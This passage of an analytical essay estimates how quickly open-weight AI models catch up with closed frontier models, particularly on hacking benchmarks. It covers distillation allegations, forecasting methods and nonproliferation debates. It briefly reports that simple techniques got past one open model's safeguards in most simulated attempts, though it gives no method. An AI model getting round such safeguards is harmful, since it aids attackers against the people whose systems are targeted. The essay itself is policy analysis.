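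Pilz and colleagues don't calculate a lag, but two more assumptions are enough to get one. Suppose that performance depends only on effective compute, which is spending multiplied by efficiency, and that the leader always has *k* times as much of it as the follower. The follower reaches the leader's current level once its own effective compute has grown *k*-fold. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then

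lag in years = ln *k* / ln *g*

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. As a rough estimate, that suggests a *k* of at least 10.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They found that between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress in algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, by a factor of 7.5, or about 3.5 per year. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that computation per dollar doubles every two years, which is a factor of about 1.4 per year. Multiplying the two yearly factors gives a *g* of about 5.

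With these values, the follower would be 17 months behind. If both companies also doubled their spending every year, *g* would be 10 and the lag would be exactly a year. But Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026, or six by its stricter rule. Open-weight developers must therefore have had help that the formula leaves out.

Falling compute requirements matter most for older capabilities. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the least compute needed to reach a low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold. Models had already passed that score in January 2023. At the frontier, they attribute 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best model in their data, to its large amount of training compute. They report that the best model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. This is probably too high, because their best early model is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI released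 the stronger GPT-4 in the same period.

The gap in benchmark scores can shrink even when the lag hasn't changed. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes earlier work by the same team on "meek" models, whose developers spend a constant amount on training compute. In the long run, these models converge with frontier models on common measures, including benchmarks with S-shaped score curves. If a leader's odds of solving a task are always ten times a follower's, the two might score 50% and 9% at first, then 91% and 50%, and later 99% and 91%. The scores converge because neither can pass 100%, but the follower can still reach each score just as long after the leader as before.

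Some tasks have a practical ceiling on performance. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. If a dangerous task has a similar ceiling, followers can catch up completely because the leaders have almost nothing left to gain.

### Limits on compute

A shortage of chips lengthens the lag by raising *k*. If *g* is 10, an increase in *k* from 10 to 30 would lengthen the lag from 12 months to almost 18.

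In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years. US export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and China will struggle to expand its own production quickly. Chinese companies can partly offset the shortage by smuggling chips or renting them through cloud services. Epoch also expected leading companies to gain more from using their own best models for research, which could widen their lead even if the compute gap stayed the same.

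Chip controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to publish more, which would shorten the lag. Jin and colleagues found that, around major US policy events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project for those associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. This is only an association, and the number of Chinese open-weight models was growing rapidly in those years anyway.

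### Cheaper use

The price of running a model mainly affects the uptake lag. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

Zhang and colleagues found that quality-adjusted prices on OpenRouter fell more slowly, by about 70% a year, or a factor of 3.3. Different samples probably explain most of the difference. The main estimate from Gundlach's team covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When the team included all models, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two.

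Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were bigger and reasoned for longer. A new capability is therefore expensive at first but soon gets cheaper. A job that costs $100 when a capability first appears might cost $10 to $20 a year later. This matters much more for mass-produced fraud, which needs many runs, than for an attack that needs only one.

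### Copying ideas

Followers don't have to make every discovery themselves. SemiAnalysis describes the gap as moving in cycles. A leading company pulls ahead with an advance, such as reasoning models, and other developers then work out how it did so and catch up.

Epoch gives two examples of fast replication. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Just knowing that an idea works can persuade a rival to spend money on it.

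Epoch doubts that copying alone can make up for a tenfold compute gap. Even a developer that understood an advance on the day of its release would need to train a new model, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy everything. Leading companies can borrow ideas too, especially from developers that publish their models.

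Because the lag shrinks and grows in cycles, forecasting from a single measurement is risky. The lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, when open-weight developers had just caught up on reasoning. A forecaster who assumed it would stay that short would have underestimated later lags.

### Allegations of distillation

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, by training another model on its answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models against the owners' terms.

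In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, the argument turned to Kimi K3. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the American claims and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

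The US government made its broadest accusation of distillation on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It also alleges that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot on 30 September.

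China's commerce ministry rejected the agencies' claims the day after they appeared. A spokesperson called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. Anthropic's figures deserve more weight than the advisory because the company can count requests to its own model, although it competes with the companies it accuses. But its figures don't measure how much the data from those requests improved anyone's model.

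### How much distillation shortens the lag

The U.S. agencies say distillation makes development timelines "significantly shorter", but they don't estimate how much time it saves. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Some of its evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1's outputs to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Distillation cut the compute needed by several orders of magnitude on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, but only several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but its developers combined distillation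 with other methods, so Epoch treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound.

A several-fold saving is roughly enough to explain the shorter measured lag. With *g* at 10, reducing the effective compute gap from 10 to 3.3 shortens the lag from 12 months to just over six, and reducing it to 2 shortens the lag to less than four. These numbers are rough, and copied ideas could explain some of the difference.

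The scores of the models distilled from R1 show how much a smaller model loses. AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

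On MATH alone, the 7B model seems to have almost caught up with R1, but on GPQA it is more than 22 points behind. A lag measured on a benchmark that suits distillation will therefore underestimate the lag for other abilities.

Distillation may do even more to shorten the time a capability takes to reach home computers. R1 uses only 37 billion parameters at a time but has 671 billion in total, so at 4 bits per parameter it needs about 336 gigabytes of memory. The distilled 32B model needs 16 gigabytes, so it fits on one gaming graphics card.

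Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes a White House memorandum's claim that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He cites the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

GLM-5.3 is a stronger counterexample. The agencies allege that by mid-2026 Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 for distillation. GLM-5.3 scored well above GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, though different testers ran the two models. If Z.ai did use that data for GLM-5.3, other training must have contributed for it to outperform a model it was distilled from. Epoch similarly notes that reasoning usually requires a model to learn from its own trial and error as well as from another model's answers.

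Distillation is also hard to separate from the ordinary work of building a model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that much of this work is producing synthetic data, meaning text that models write for training. A developer that lost access to one American model could use another model, or its own, to produce some of that data, so the lag would grow by less than the time distillation now saves.

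### Whether developers publish

Followers may catch up quickly, but the capability lag ends only when one of them publishes its weights. Most Chinese laboratories were publishing their weights as of March 2026, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). The Chinese government encourages this, and Jin et al. quote President Xi Jinping calling for open-source development at a conference in 2026.

Companies have moved both toward and away from publishing model weights. Baidu had committed to closed models but then published the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as a reason. Alibaba, one of the largest publishers of open-weight models, has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed, according to Epoch.

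Meta has changed its policy on open models more than once. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in favour of them in July 2024. By April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. In October, Interconnects introduced an article about Meta's latest releases with the words "US open weights are back!"

The effect of withholding weights depends on who has the next-best model. Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 added at most eleven days to the lag. If Moonshot stopped publishing, another Chinese developer might soon fill the gap. If every Chinese developer stopped, the best remaining open-weight models would be American, and in early December 2026 the best of those was almost six months behind the frontier. A government could cause such a halt by restricting the export of weights.

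Developers also have a commercial reason to delay releasing weights. Zhang and colleagues note that most of the revenue from open-weight models on OpenRouter goes to outside hosts. A leading version loses half its revenue share within about three months of its launch period. A developer that held back the weights for that long could avoid competing with outside hosts while the model is most valuable. If all the leading open-weight developers did this, the lag could grow by as much as three months.

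### When developers release new versions

Closed developers also choose when to release. Zhang and colleagues model this as a game between two identical companies. Each month, a company can pay a fixed cost to release a version that uses the latest research, or keep selling its existing version. Customers choose between the two companies' versions and an open-weight alternative.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a company gains more market share by moving ahead than it loses by falling behind. In a market with three evenly matched companies, each starts with 27%. Moving ahead by 0.3 standard deviations of capability raises a company's share to 46%, a gain of 19 points, while falling behind by the same amount lowers it to 14%, a loss of 13 points. In the two-company game, each company therefore tries to overtake the other, and they never release in the same month.

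In the model, how often the two companies release depends on the cost of a release. If a release costs 0.6% of the market's annual revenue, each company releases four times a year. At 4%, each releases only three times in two years. Between 1% and 3%, the model doesn't settle into a stable pattern, because whenever one company switches to its best response, the other's best response changes.

The game shows how release timing can affect the measured lag, although it doesn't cover the decision to publish weights. If the two companies together make eight evenly spaced releases a year, the best version on sale is on average about three weeks behind the latest research, compared with two months if they make three. If releases became more expensive, closed capabilities would reach the market later, and the measured lag would be shorter even if open-weight developers were no faster.

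The model greatly simplifies the market. In the real data, Anthropic, which led in revenue for most of the period, typically released a frontier version one week after a rival did, but the interval in the game is at least a month.

### Models that closed developers hold back

Companies can also keep a model to themselves or offer it only to selected customers. Suppose a company has a model for three months before selling it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after it goes on sale. The lag measured from the sale date is four months, but the capability took seven months to reach an open-weight model.

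Restricting a model could also make the true lag longer, because rivals can't distil a model they don't have access to. The one clear case suggests the effect may be small. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April 2026, but by August Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had nearly matched its ExploitBench score. Other strong American models were on sale in those months, so Z.ai could have distilled them instead.

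Stealing a model's weights would bypass all these delays. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, governments or major terrorist groups might try to steal a leading model. A thief with suitable hardware could run it immediately, without training anything. If the thief published the weights, the capability lag would end that day. If the thief kept them secret, the measured lag would not change, even though the developer had lost control of the model.

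## Building and checking a forecast

A useful forecast starts with a question that later evidence can settle. The forecaster picks a test and a score to represent the capability, then a threshold of use, such as five outside hosts or a million downloads. They then use past cases to estimate how likely different lengths of the capability lag and the uptake lag are. Adding the two lags gives a range of dates, each with a probability.

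Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a good worked example because much of the evidence was available by December.

### When would an open-weight model match Mythos Preview?

The simplest method is to assume that the last measured lag will persist. In July, AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking. Adding that lag to 7 April gives a match between 7 August and 7 November 2026, with a midpoint in late September. AISI did not make this forecast, and it warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

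Another method is to extend the trend in the lag. AISI's earlier range, for 2025 models, was six to ten months, so the midpoint fell from 8 months to 5.5 in about a year. If it kept falling at that rate, the lag for Mythos Preview would be about 4.8 months, and an open model would match it at the end of August. The trend can't continue for long, because the lag would reach zero in mid-2028 and then become negative.

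A forecaster could also extrapolate from the ExploitBench scores that UK AISI and CAISI measured for GLM-5.2 (24%) and Kimi K3 (32%), whose weights were released 41 days apart. If scores kept rising at that rate, an open-weight model would reach Mythos Preview's 57.2% in early December.

The three dates are more than three months apart, although all the methods use official test results from the same summer. Survival analysis, a fourth method, also uses the capability levels that no open-weight model has reached yet, including one set by Mythos Preview.

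### What happened

Even the forecast's target was ambiguous, because Mythos Preview had more than one version. In AISI's first tests, it completed the 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version completed it in six of ten. An open-weight model that succeeded in four of ten attempts would therefore match the earlier version but not the newer one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that the defenders Anthropic chose received the much stronger of two versions, while some benchmark results came from the weaker one.

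Kimi K3's weights came out on 27 July, before the forecast window opened, and the model fell short. GLM-5.3's weights followed on 25 August, 4.6 months after Mythos Preview was announced.

| Test | Who scored the open-weight model | Mythos Preview | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | UK AISI and CAISI | 57.2% | 32% (Kimi K3) |
| Network attack, average steps out of 32 | UK AISI and CAISI | 22 (first version tested) | 17 (Kimi K3) |
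| ExploitBench | Z.ai, the model's developer | 57.2% | 54.4% (GLM-5.3) |
| Cyber ECI | Epoch AI | 165 | 160 (GLM-5.3) |

GLM-5.3 was almost level on the developer's own score. The 2.8-point gap is worth little more than one of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. Outside tests support a large improvement but don't confirm the exact figure. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's own scores imply a 2.2-fold improvement. Doubling the official scores for GLM-5.2 gives 43% to 48%, which is above GPT-5.5 but below Mythos Preview.

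Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) described the same results more cautiously.

On Epoch AI's index, the forecast had clearly not come true by 23 October, when 6.5 months had passed. GLM-5.3 was still the top open-weight model, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it five points below Mythos Preview, though they note that some scores on the index come from only a few tests. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, three days before the window closed, so on this index the forecast could succeed only if that model scored at least 165.

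The forecast was therefore right if it meant that an open-weight model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could, but probably wrong if it meant that one could match Mythos Preview's hacking ability across many tests. A forecaster who hadn't chosen between these meanings in advance could claim success either way.

The official trend line did worst on exploit building, where it pointed to December but the near-match came in August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company attributed all the gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. Two months of such training can easily make a trend line based on two earlier models inaccurate.

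The Cyber ECI results also show how a forecaster can misread a lag. Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, apparently counting back from mid-October, when Epoch published the figure. The first closed model known to have reached GLM-5.3's score of 160 was Mythos Preview, 4.6 months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Among models on general sale, the first was GPT-5.5, 4.1 months before. To predict when an open model will next match a closed one, a forecaster needs the lag at release, because the longer figure includes seven weeks after GLM-5.3 had already caught up.

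### Keeping the unmatched cases

This table includes five hacking results that open-weight models matched. It also includes Mythos Preview's Cyber ECI score, which a list of past matches would leave out because no open-weight model had reached it by 23 October. Outside testers scored all six.

| Closed result | First open-weight match | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4.3 |
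| Claude Opus 4.5, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, network attack (16 steps) | Kimi K3 (17 steps) | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4, Cyber ECI (157) | GLM-5.3 (160) | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, network attack | GLM-5.2 | 6.7 |
| Mythos Preview, network attack (22 steps) | None by 27 July | More than 3.6 |
| Mythos Preview, Cyber ECI (165) | None by 23 October | More than 6.5 |

The five matches took 5.5 months on average, and only one took longer than six. A forecaster who looked only at these would give a new capability an 80% chance of spreading within six months.

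Survival analysis comes from medicine, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. Its standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, goes through the matches in order of lag. At each one it asks what share of the cases still waiting at that point found a match, and multiplies together the shares that didn't:

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ)

*S*(*t*) is the chance that a capability is still unmatched after *t* months. For each lag up to *t*, *n*ᵢ is the number of cases still unmatched just before that lag, and *d*ᵢ is the number matched at that lag.

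The network-attack result for Mythos Preview drops out at 3.6 months, before any match, so it has no effect. Six cases were still waiting at 4.3 months, and one found a match, which leaves 5/6. At 5.0 months it was one of the remaining five, and at 5.7 months two of the remaining four. The chance of waiting longer than six months is therefore

5/6 × 4/5 × 2/4 = 1/3

or 33%, compared with 20% when the unmatched cases are left out. The median is 5.7 months either way. Dropping censored cases mainly hides the long waits.

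The estimate falls to zero after 6.7 months only because the longest wait in the table happened to end in a match. It can't show how long Mythos Preview's score of 165 will go unmatched, since only one case in the table lasted longer than that score already had by October. The cases also overlap, because four open-weight models supplied all the matches. If an earlier open-weight model also passed GPT-5.4 on the Cyber ECI, the lag for GPT-5.4 should be shorter. A serious forecast would need dozens of capability levels from many developers.

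Survival analysis also assumes that the unmatched cases resemble the matched ones. AISI in effect warned in July that they might not. If Mythos Preview's jump came from something unusually hard for open-weight developers to copy, its lag could be longer than any in the table.

### Adding the uptake lag

How much the uptake lag adds to the total lag depends on the threshold for wide use. If five outside hosts are enough, it seems to add nothing, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both had that many on the day their weights came out. GLM-5.3 took at most 15 days to reach OpenRouter's top ten. If GLM-5.3 counts as matching Mythos Preview, the total lag by that threshold was at most 5.1 months.

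A threshold of one million downloads leaves much more uncertainty. Suppose that in July a forecaster considered capability lags of 4, 5, 6 and 7 months equally likely. Of six large models with published download records, three reached a million downloads within a month, one took between two and three months, and two took more than three. Rounding up gives probabilities of 1/2 for an uptake lag of one month, 1/6 for three months, and 1/3 for six months. The six-month figure is partly a guess, because GLM-4.7 had not reached a million downloads when its record ended.

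Adding each capability lag to each uptake lag gives twelve possible totals. Each combination's probability is the product of its two lags' probabilities. For example, a capability lag of 5 months and an uptake lag of 3 months have a combined probability of 1/4 × 1/6, or about 4%.

| Months after 7 April 2026 | Date | Chance that downloads have passed one million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 September 2026 | 13% |
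| 6 | 7 October 2026 | 25% |
| 7 | 7 November 2026 | 42% |
| 8 | 7 December 2026 | 58% |
| 10 | 7 February 2027 | 75% |
| 12 | 7 April 2027 | 92% |

The forecast gives an 80% chance of a date between September 2026 and April 2027, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one. Uncertainty about uptake accounts for 80% of the total variance, so better download data would narrow this range more than better hacking tests, which would hardly narrow it.

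The calculation treats the two lags as independent, but they may not be. The first open-weight model to match a famous closed one gets a lot of attention, which should speed up its adoption. But it could also be very large, as Kimi K3 was, so fewer people can run it.

### Weighting the lag by use

The capability lag describes the best open-weight model, which most people don't use. A usage-weighted lag describes the models that handle most of the traffic. It starts from their average capability,

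*A* = Σ *w*ᵢ*θ*ᵢ

where *θ*ᵢ is the capability score of open-weight model *i* and *w*ᵢ its share of the tokens that open-weight models process. The lag is the time since a closed model first scored *A*.

Yicai Global reports OpenRouter totals for four Chinese models in the week ended 22 November 2026. Together, they processed 49% of all tokens on the platform. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 processed 63% of the four models' combined tokens, V4.1-Flash 15%, GLM-5.3-Flash 12% and Tencent's Hunyuan Hy4 flash 10%. These shares can serve as *w*ᵢ if all four models are open-weight.

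All four are missing ECI scores, so the lag can be calculated only for assumed averages. The dates in this table come from Epoch AI's May 2026 scores.

| Assumed average ECI score | First closed model at that level | Usage-weighted lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 153 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 12.1 |
| 155 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 9.5 |
| 157 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 8.6 |
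| 159 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | 7.0 |

The row for 157 is the most plausible stand-in, because Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheap closed model from early September, had that score. That row suggests that the most-used open-weight models were eight to nine months behind. The best open-weight model was much closer. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model less than three months old that week.

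An accurate score for V4.1-Flash-1017 would remove most of the uncertainty in the average, because a five-point error in that score would move the average by more than three points. The same error for Hy4 flash would move it by half a point. All the scores should also come from the same edition of the index.

An average is the wrong measure for a rare but dangerous skill. If 90% of tokens go to models that score 150 and 10% to a model that scores 165, the average is 151.5, so the stronger model raises it by only 1.5 points. For hacking, it would be more useful to count the tokens processed by models above a chosen score. That count can grow while the usage-weighted lag gets longer, if use of cheap models grows even faster.

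### Published forecasts

The most precise published date for a frontier open-source model is 3 December 2026, which appears in the title of Dborin's *Prediction* (2026). The date comes from extrapolating the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index alone, and Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, doubted it. The average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but most of the other lags had grown moderately.

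According to Raschka's figures, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on 3 December, so the shrinking line missed by 3.1 months and the flat line by a little under two. The comparison is rough because Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. He chose it because the tests behind the Intelligence Index change between versions. Those changes may also make it impossible to score a forecast tied to the Intelligence Index.

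Other published forecasts are harder to check. In April 2026 Epoch AI expected the gap between American and Chinese developers to stay about as wide for two or three years, but it did not say how the gap should be measured. Its own dated estimates of the open-weight lag could be used. A lag well below the four months estimated for May 2026 would then count against the forecast if it lasted into 2028. Both sides are moving quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models implied.

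Osman forecast that a model running on one gaming card would match GLM-5.2 by about the end of 2027. A tester could check this by running the best model that fits in 32 gigabytes of memory through the tests that CAISI gave GLM-5.2. Anthropic's expectation in April that Mythos Preview's abilities would "eventually" spread is harder to score. It had no date, so no delay could have proved it wrong.

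None of these forecasts included probabilities for a series of dates, which a forecasting site such as Metaculus or a panel of experts could add. The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For a forecast of a date, the scorer can set several deadlines, score the probability that the event happens by each one, and average the scores.

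The July forecast for Mythos Preview gives equal chances of a match after 4, 5, 6 or 7 months. The probability of a match is therefore 25% by 7 August, 50% by 7 September, 75% by 7 October and 100% by 7 November. If GLM-5.3 counts as the match, the forecast's average score is 0.09, which is very good. If nothing matched Mythos Preview by 7 November, the average score is 0.47, much worse than always forecasting 50%.

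A more careful forecaster would have given 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% instead, leaving a 20% chance of no match by November. That forecast scores 0.15 if GLM-5.3 counts as a match and 0.30 if no model does. The extra caution worsens the score by 0.06 in the first case and improves it by 0.17 in the second.

The wording of the question affected the score more than the forecaster's caution did. A good question would specify the version of the closed model, the edition of the index, who must run the test and whether a near-tie counts. For a panel, scoring each expert's probabilities is better than scoring the median date. A median of November could mean that everyone expected November, or that half expected August and the rest expected no match for years.

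## What the lag means for nonproliferation strategies

A nonproliferation strategy tries to limit who has dangerous AI capabilities by restricting access to chips, weights, know-how or the models themselves. If open-weight models match each new hacking capability within four to seven months, such a strategy mainly delays the spread of these capabilities. Its supporters and critics disagree about how long the delay can last, what drawbacks the strategy has, and whether defenders could do enough in that time to matter.

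### What each strategy delays

Chip controls, which limit who can buy advanced AI processors, mainly lengthen the capability lag. They can also slow the uptake of the largest open-weight models, but they have much less effect on smaller ones. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, its weights need 160 gigabytes of memory, which takes at least five RTX 5090 gaming cards. Five cards cost up to $12,500. In a personal blog post, *A year to fix security*, jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings can run the model day and night, and that it can attack computer systems with hardly any human involvement.

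Securing weights means protecting a closed model's files from theft and leaks. This can prevent a theft from shortening the lag, but it doesn't lengthen the lag.

Restricted access means offering the strongest models only to approved users. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reports that in July the US government began deciding which organisations could use the newest models. Restriction keeps attackers away from the closed model and may hinder distillation, but it can't stop another developer from reaching the same capability independently.

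Limits on publishing weights directly delay the end of the capability lag, but only if every developer near the frontier follows them. Suppose three developers match a closed model after four, five and seven months. If only the first keeps its weights private, the lag grows by one month. If the first two do, it grows by three. A ban in the United States alone would not have changed the lag in early December 2026, because the best open-weight model was Chinese. Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push users around the world towards Chinese models.

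### The case for denial

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out an unusually complete nonproliferation plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want to keep AI that could help people make weapons of mass destruction away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. This part of their strategy does not aim to keep such AI from China. They think protecting weights from the most capable governments could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, so they aim to protect them only from terrorists and disloyal insiders.

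Hendrycks and colleagues think a technology that favours defenders should spread widely, but one that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe should not. They put engineered pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure in the second group. A cure takes far longer to develop than a virus takes to spread. Power and water systems can go years or decades without security fixes, because operators can't interrupt them or the software's maker has gone out of business, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is much safer.

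They give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had limited expertise, yet the attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group could do far worse with help from AI.

One nonproliferation proposal would control chips by requiring sellers of high-end processors to obtain licences and report where each one goes. Inspectors would check these reports, and the chips could report their location and shut down if someone moved them to an unauthorised country. The proposal also includes an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Companies would filter dangerous requests to closed models, while researchers who proved their identity and need could get fuller access.

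Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution to malicious use" but say that it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. By their account, its value depends on how long the delay lasts and how governments use it.

### The case for adapting

Before *Superintelligence Strategy* raised the question of preparation, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced systems. They urged governments to also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

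Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, applies this idea to the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues. She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier, but thinks their plan has the wrong target. A policy aimed at the frontier can focus on the few companies with the largest computing clusters. But a terrorist needs only a fixed level of capability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the power grid, and reaching that level gets cheaper every year. To keep that capability out of reach indefinitely, governments would have to watch a growing number of people with ever smaller computers.

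Toner calls the lag an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to train infrastructure operators, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA and invest in vaccines. She offers these as examples, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

She does support some restrictions, including keeping new frontier models private for a while and delaying open equivalents. The other way to give defenders more time is to forecast dangerous capabilities before they appear. With six months' warning and a four-month lag, defenders would have ten months to prepare.

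The two sides are closer on this than they sound, because both want to delay the spread and prepare in the meantime. They disagree about how intrusive the controls should be and how long governments should keep them. Toner says that when she presses supporters of nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of only a year or two.

Her strategy could fail too. She warns that several new threats could arrive at once, or that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking. In the second case, there would be no lag in which to prepare. A short lag also makes adaptation as difficult as denial, since four months is little time to reorganise a water company's security.

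In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation more strongly. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that criminals can ignore licensing rules. They also think that concentrating AI in a few companies makes society more fragile. If thousands of applications depend on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Windows. A country that relied on secrecy would also have few other defences if the weights leaked.

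They prefer resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. This includes early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and incentives for software makers to use AI for defence. It also includes promoting open models, which they recommend cautiously because they accept that open release could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if someone built one.

In a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point to earlier tools that find software flaws automatically. Anyone could download these tools, which had been better than people at large-scale searches for years, yet they came to be used mainly for defense. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful, as when internet worms were new and teenagers could bring down major shopping and search sites. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies to work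 together, which the US government does badly.

### Defenders use these models too

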